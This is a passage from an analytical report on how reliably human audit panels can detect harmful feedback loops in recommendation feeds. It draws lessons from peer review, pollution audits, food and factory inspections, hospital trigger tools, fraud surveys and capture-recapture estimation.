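If reviewers differ mainly in strictness, an analyst can estimate each person's average strictness and subtract it. Removing these differences entirely would raise the reliability of one review from 0.26 to 0.38 for chronic lung disease, but only from 0.16 to 0.20 for acute illness. The correction requires each reviewer to rate enough comparable cases.

The 2014 NeurIPS chairs made a similar correction. They modelled each score as

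score = quality the reviewers agree on + reviewer's strictness + reviewer's own opinion of the paper.

The variances of the three terms were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So strictness explained only about 9 per cent of the variation, and half of what remained after the correction was individual opinion.

Explicit criteria can also reduce differences of opinion, but they may leave out what matters. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting their references. The committees would agree and still choose badly. Clinicians who counted only videos tagged as dieting would have the same problem.

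Findings from two different conferences suggest that discussion can bring reviewers closer to their colleagues without bringing them much closer to another committee. Kargaran and colleagues, cited by Huang, found that disagreement among ICLR reviewers fell by roughly 9 to 10 per cent after authors replied to the reviews. But in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where two committees reviewed the same papers, the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 at first and 0.586 at the end. For 24 of those papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

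Discussion can still help, because a reviewer who finds an incorrect proof can show it to the others. But to learn how reproducible its conclusions are, an audit panel should give some of the same trajectories to a second panel that has not spoken to the first.

### What agreement says about accuracy

The disagreement rate gives a minimum error rate. If each NeurIPS paper had a right decision, one of the committees was wrong every time they disagreed. They disagreed on 23 per cent of papers, so their average error rate was at least 11.5 per cent. It could have been higher, because both committees may have been wrong about some of the papers they agreed on.

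Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the scores predicted citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

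This is weaker evidence against the reviewers than it may seem. Accepted papers mostly had high scores, and any correlation is harder to detect when scores fall in a narrow range. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, as the authors acknowledge. Auditors of a feed have a similar problem if they test their judgements against later complaints, because many harmed users never complain.

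### Pollution auditors with a different paymaster

Reviewers may also see a fault and not report it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, much as large platforms do under the DSA. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system:

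- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Other plants reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees for each audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

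Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings under both systems. The regression results imply these shares of readings above the legal limit:

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 16% | 44% |
| New system | 33% | 39% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the auditors seem to have already known how to measure pollution. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

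The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat readings or the higher fee. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a well-paid auditor could still accept a bribe if nobody checked the readings.

A regulator could use the same assignment and payment rules for audits of feeds, but the bonus would be harder to copy. Instruments can measure smoke twice, so matching the second reading is a reasonable test of accuracy. A clinician paid more for matching a second clinician would have a reason to guess the usual opinion and withhold an unusual but correct one. It would be better to base the bonus on seeded cases, whose answers are known.

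### Food inspectors at the end of the day

Inspectors' results can also vary when they have no reason to please anyone. Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections, which averaged about 2.4 violations each. Inspectors cited fewer violations when they had already spent more time inspecting that day, or when a visit might keep them past their usual finishing time. They cited more after inspecting another business that had done poorly.

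An earlier draft, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), reports that inspectors cited 3.15 per cent fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, and 5.07 per cent fewer on visits that might run late. By those figures, an inspector would cite about 9 per cent fewer violations on her fourth visit of the day than on her first, or 14 per cent fewer if the fourth might also run late.

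*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* estimates that inspectors would detect 11 per cent more violations in a best case where the daily schedule has no effect and their extra strictness after a bad inspection doubles. The estimate assumes that the extra citations would be correct. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the study had no repeat inspections to test this, so it cannot rule out that some inspectors became too strict after a bad visit.

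An audit panel can deal with much of this easily. Suppose clinicians read feeds from the old version of a model every morning and feeds from the new version every afternoon. If they flag fewer cases as they tire, the new version will look safer even if nothing has improved. Shuffling the trajectories from both versions separately for each clinician prevents this bias, though tired clinicians will still miss faults. Spreading seeded cases through the day would show how many more they miss in the afternoon.

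### How close these tasks are to reading a trajectory

| Task | Is there a later true answer? | Does the reviewer get quick feedback? | Is the standard stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating medical care | Seldom. The outcome is known, but not what other care would have achieved | Not as part of the review | More so where the medical evidence is strong |
| Reviewing conference papers | Only rough signs, such as citations years later | Other reviewers' opinions, but not the right answer | Partly. Much depends on individual opinion |
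| Measuring pollution | Yes, approximately, from a prompt repeat reading | No. In Gujarat, auditors under the new system saw how their first-year readings scored only when the bonus began | Yes, a numerical limit |
| Inspecting food businesses | Possibly, from a prompt repeat visit | Not about missed violations | Mostly. Inspectors interpret written rules |
| Judging a recommendation trajectory | For a loop, usually only from a randomised comparison | Only on seeded cases | Only if the panel agrees on one beforehand |

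Rating medical care seems the closest match to these audits, because the physician reads a sequence of decisions and responses and judges whether a different decision would have been better for the patient. A panel planning its first audit could therefore assume a reliability between 0.16 and 0.46 for one clinician's harm ratings. It could replace this guess with its own figure once two clinicians have independently read the same 100 trajectories.

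Questions about loops need a separate agreement figure, because clinicians may agree for the wrong reason. If the trajectories do not contain enough evidence to identify a loop, two clinicians who always blame the model will agree just as well as two who always give the correct answer, "cannot tell".

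## How many faults audits find in other fields

Two clinicians who rate the same 100 trajectories can measure how well they agree, but not what share of the faults they found, because nobody knows how many there are.

Hospitals have the same problem with adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. According to *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, estimates of the share of acute-care inpatients who have one vary widely, from 3 to 40 per cent, because these events are hard to detect. One solution is to search the same cases again with a more thorough method and treat the number of faults it finds as the total. The thorough method probably misses some faults too, so this tends to overstate the share that the first method found.

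### Three ways to look for harm in hospitals

*‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods on the records of 795 randomly chosen patients who had stayed in three large US hospitals in October 2004.

- Voluntary reports depend on staff telling the hospital about an injury.
- The Patient Safety Indicators are automatic. Software searches the codes that hospitals assign at discharge for signs of harm.
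- The Global Trigger Tool is a method for reading records. Reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, look for triggers such as an abnormal laboratory result or an antidote. When they find one, they read further to see whether care had injured the patient, and a physician checks their conclusion.

At one hospital, a separate physician-led team also read everything available about each patient, including records from outside that stay. This fuller review identified patients with at least one adverse event, and the last column shows what share of them each method found.

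| Method | Adverse events found at all three hospitals | Harmed patients identified at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

Staff had reported only about 1 per cent of the 393 known events, although all three hospitals had well-established safety programmes. Similarly, a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, concluded that voluntary reports capture about 4 per cent of the events that reviewers find with triggers.

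The Global Trigger Tool found 90 per cent of all events but may have missed half of the fatal ones. Eight events ended in death, and the researchers credited four of these to the tool and four to the automatic indicators. The three methods' counts add up to exactly 393, the total number of events, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event only once. In the first case, the tool missed four of the eight deaths. Eight deaths are too few to estimate that share well, but an audit panel should still check separately how many of the worst faults it finds.

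The tool may also do less well elsewhere. All the researchers had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool and paid for part of the study. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reports averages across earlier and later studies. The tool's average sensitivity was 86.6 per cent, and it correctly cleared an average of 68.2 per cent of patients without an adverse event, compared with 100 per cent at Classen and colleagues' hospital. These averages are uncertain because only 10 of the 75 studies that used the tool reported such figures.

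An operator that waits for its staff to report feedback loops will probably hear about few of them. Reading trajectories more thoroughly might not find the rest. A physician can often recognise an injury from one patient's record, but reading a trajectory seldom reveals a loop. A more thorough search for loops would have to use a randomised comparison.

### How frauds first come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys people who investigate fraud. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips led to the discovery of 43 per cent of the frauds, internal audits 15 per cent, management reviews 13 per cent and external audits only about 2 per cent.

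In the US and Canada, 74 per cent of the organisations had external audits of their financial statements, but these audits were the first to find only 2 per cent of the frauds there.

The figures are shares of detected frauds, so they do not measure coverage, and neither do published case reports. Undetected frauds matter less when comparing methods, because their number is the same for every method.

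Even so, the survey probably makes external audits look worse than they are. It counts only the first discovery, so a fraud that an audit would have found a month after a tip is credited only to the tip. Each investigator described only the largest case they had worked on, and only 2 per cent of the respondents were external auditors. External auditors' main task is also to check whether the accounts are accurate in all important respects, rather than to look for fraud, and a small theft may make little difference to that accuracy.

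The frauds that external auditors found tended to involve larger losses than those discovered through tips. This suggests that audits and tips uncover somewhat different frauds, and that an organisation that gave up either one would miss some.

More than half of the tips came from employees, and another 21 per cent came from customers. A video service could likewise take complaints from users, parents and teachers. These would be particularly useful for finding faults that affect only small groups, which a random sample of trajectories can easily miss. If ten families who speak the same minority language complain about dieting videos, clinicians can read more trajectories from that group.

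But people may be much worse at noticing a feedback loop than at noticing fraud. In the survey, 84 per cent of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, whereas a loop has no culprit whose behaviour might look suspicious. A loop may also work by withholding things, and people cannot complain about missing something they do not know they should have had. Ana, the pupil whose maths app gradually stopped offering her hard exercises, might just conclude that she was bad at maths.

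Feedback loops should be easier to investigate than fraud in one respect, because a recommendation model does not tamper with its logs to avoid an audit. Fraudsters tried to conceal what they did in 89 per cent of the cases, for example by creating or altering documents. The evidence of a loop may still exist if the operator recorded which items users were shown.

### Factory auditors who record different numbers of violations

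Many companies hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors answered yes or no to a list of possible violations, such as a locked emergency exit, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

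Nobody knows how many violations each factory really had, so the researchers compared audits of the same factory by different teams, allowing for other factors such as the year and how often auditors had visited before.

| Difference between audits | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more of the firm's courses | +2% |
| All women instead of all men | +6% |
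| Men and women instead of all men | +7% |
| At least one member had audited the factory before | −4% |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | −8% |

Teams that included someone with a graduate degree did not record significantly more violations. Training in specific auditing skills, such as spotting manipulated pay records, seems to have mattered more than general education. Seven extra courses were associated with about one more recorded violation.

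The effects multiply in the researchers' model, so a mixed-gender team of newcomers paid by the buyer would record about 21 per cent more violations than an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the factory. If the first team's findings are all real, the second team finds at most about 83 per cent of the violations.

The extra findings may not all be real, because training can make auditors stricter without making them more accurate. The firm chose teams mainly for their language skills and availability, which makes it less likely that the best-trained auditors went to the worst factories. But without a second, more thorough inspection, we cannot tell which team was closer to the truth.

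The comparison also doesn't reveal violations that every team missed. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012, a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of them, and both clearly violated the standard the auditors had applied.

Auditors of feeds could also become too used to a service or too dependent on its money, so it makes sense to replace part of the panel from time to time. The effect of mixed-gender teams, however, may not carry over to feeds. The researchers' interviews suggested that factory workers, who are often women, speak more openly to female auditors. A clinician who reads logs does not need anyone to talk, although the team's make-up could matter if the panel also interviewed users.

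A locked exit is also much easier to identify than a loop, since a second inspector can simply try the door.

### How to estimate what two reviewers missed

If no more thorough method is available, two independent reviewers can use the overlap between their findings to estimate the total number of faults. Suppose they read the same trajectories. The first finds 30 real faults and the second finds 20, and 10 of these faults are the same. Together they have found 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 different faults.

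The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 30 faults, or one-third. If she is equally good at finding the other faults, her 20 must be one-third of the total, so the total is 60. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ faults and have m in common, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Here it is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. The reviewers have therefore found about two-thirds of the faults and missed about 20.

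Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count the marked fish in the next catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) calls the formula the Lincoln–Petersen estimator and credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes its use with two independent groups of software testers.

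Chance affects the estimate a great deal when the numbers are this small. The overlap could easily have been 8 or 12 instead of 10, which would have changed the estimate to 75 or 50. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) reports that software teams need at least four inspectors to get suitable estimates from this kind of model. At 50 minutes a trajectory, few audits would have time for four people to review more than a small sample.

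False alarms inflate the estimate because two reviewers rarely raise the same one. Suppose 5 of the flags that only the first reviewer raised turn out to be false alarms, as do 5 of those that only the second raised. Removing them lowers the estimate from 60 to 25 × 15 / 10, or about 38. The panel should therefore use the formula only after the flags have been checked in a second stage.

The estimate also applies only to what the reviewers read. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) distinguishes estimating a defect rate from the usual problem of estimating a fixed number of defects. Suppose the two reviewers had read a random 3,000 trajectories from a service with a million. An estimated 60 faults in the sample would mean a rate of 2 per cent, or about 20,000 faulty trajectories across the service. The reviewers would have found two-thirds of the faults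 in their sample but only 0.2 per cent of all those on the service.

### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that a fault found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other fault to be found by the second. This is rarely true, since some faults are more obvious than others. In the next example, 40 of the 100 faults are obvious and 60 are subtle. Two clinicians, working separately, each find 80 per cent of the obvious faults and 10 per cent of the subtle ones.

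| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real total | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found by each clinician | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Found by both | 25.6 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Found by at least one | 38.4 | 11.4 | 49.8 |

The formula gives 38 × 38 / 26.2, or about 55 faults. The clinicians would believe they had found 90 per cent of the faults when they had really found half. Their findings overlap so much because both mostly found the obvious faults, but under the formula a large overlap means that few faults remain to be found.

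The estimate is worse when both clinicians miss an entire type of fault. Suppose the 60 faults in the earlier estimate are all in videos that openly promote dieting, and another 60 are in harmful "recovery" videos that neither clinician recognises. The second group adds nothing to either clinician's count or to the overlap, so the estimate stays at 60. The clinicians have actually found 40 of the 120 faults, or one-third.

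This is a serious problem when all the auditors have had the same training, because a third clinician from the same course would probably find many of the same faults. A former patient might find different ones. If she found 20 real faults and only 5 were among the first clinician's 30, the estimated total from that pair would be 120 faults.

Different training can also make the estimate too high. Suppose there are 60 faults, half about dieting and half about exercise. Each of two specialists finds 20 of the 30 in her own field and 4 of the 30 in the other. On average, they would share about 5 findings, and the formula would give a total of about 108. If they shared none, it would give no finite answer. A panel should therefore calculate the estimate for several pairs, and distrust it if the results are far apart.

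Software testers can usually confirm that a fault they find is real, but clinicians who look for feedback loops often cannot. The formula then estimates only how many trajectories look suspicious to people like them. Using the formula for harmful content and testing for loops separately is safer.

### Triggers that choose what experts read

A service could also use triggers to choose which trajectories clinicians read. Software might select a trajectory if one topic's share of the feed doubled within two weeks, or if a topic returned after the user pressed "not interested". Because the software can check every trajectory, it can reach small groups that a random sample would miss.

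Triggers seem to work well in hospitals partly because harm is common there. Classen and colleagues found at least one adverse event in about a third of admissions. Harmful loops may be much rarer. In the earlier example, 10,000 of a service's million trajectories are faulty. The next table shows what a clinician could expect to find in 500 trajectories chosen in different ways. The broad triggers have the average sensitivity and specificity that Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues report for the Global Trigger Tool. The narrow triggers select half of the faulty trajectories but only 2 per cent of the sound ones.

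| How the service chooses trajectories | Faulty trajectories among the 500 she reads | Faulty trajectories she could never receive |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 0 |
| Broad triggers | 13 | 1,340 |
| Narrow triggers | 101 | 5,000 |

With narrow triggers, she reads 20 times as many faulty trajectories as she would with a random sample. But the triggers miss half of the faults, and she can't find those however carefully she reads. If the triggers depend on words that are common in dieting videos, they will miss the videos that use the language of recovery.

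Designers of hospital triggers also have the advantage of knowing what tends to follow an injury. For example, doctors give an antidote when a patient has had too much of a drug. Nobody has a tested list of signs that reliably follow a feedback loop, and the traces described earlier could all have harmless causes. Even in medicine, Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues found that the share of correct alerts for individual triggers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so the operator of a recommendation model would need to test each of its own triggers.

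The panel can estimate what share of faults the triggers miss by also reading a random sample. If clinicians confirm 12 faults in that sample and the triggers would have selected only 7 of them, the triggers catch about 58 per cent of the faults that these clinicians can recognise. The other 5 may suggest new triggers.

Continuing to take such samples helps, even if they are small. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, used 20 random records from each month of a four-year period, 960 in total. For a recommendation model, regular sampling can also catch faults that retraining may produce and that none of the old triggers describe. But with faults in only 1 per cent of trajectories, sampling 20 a month would find about 2 faulty ones a year, so most services would need a much larger sample than the hospital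 did.
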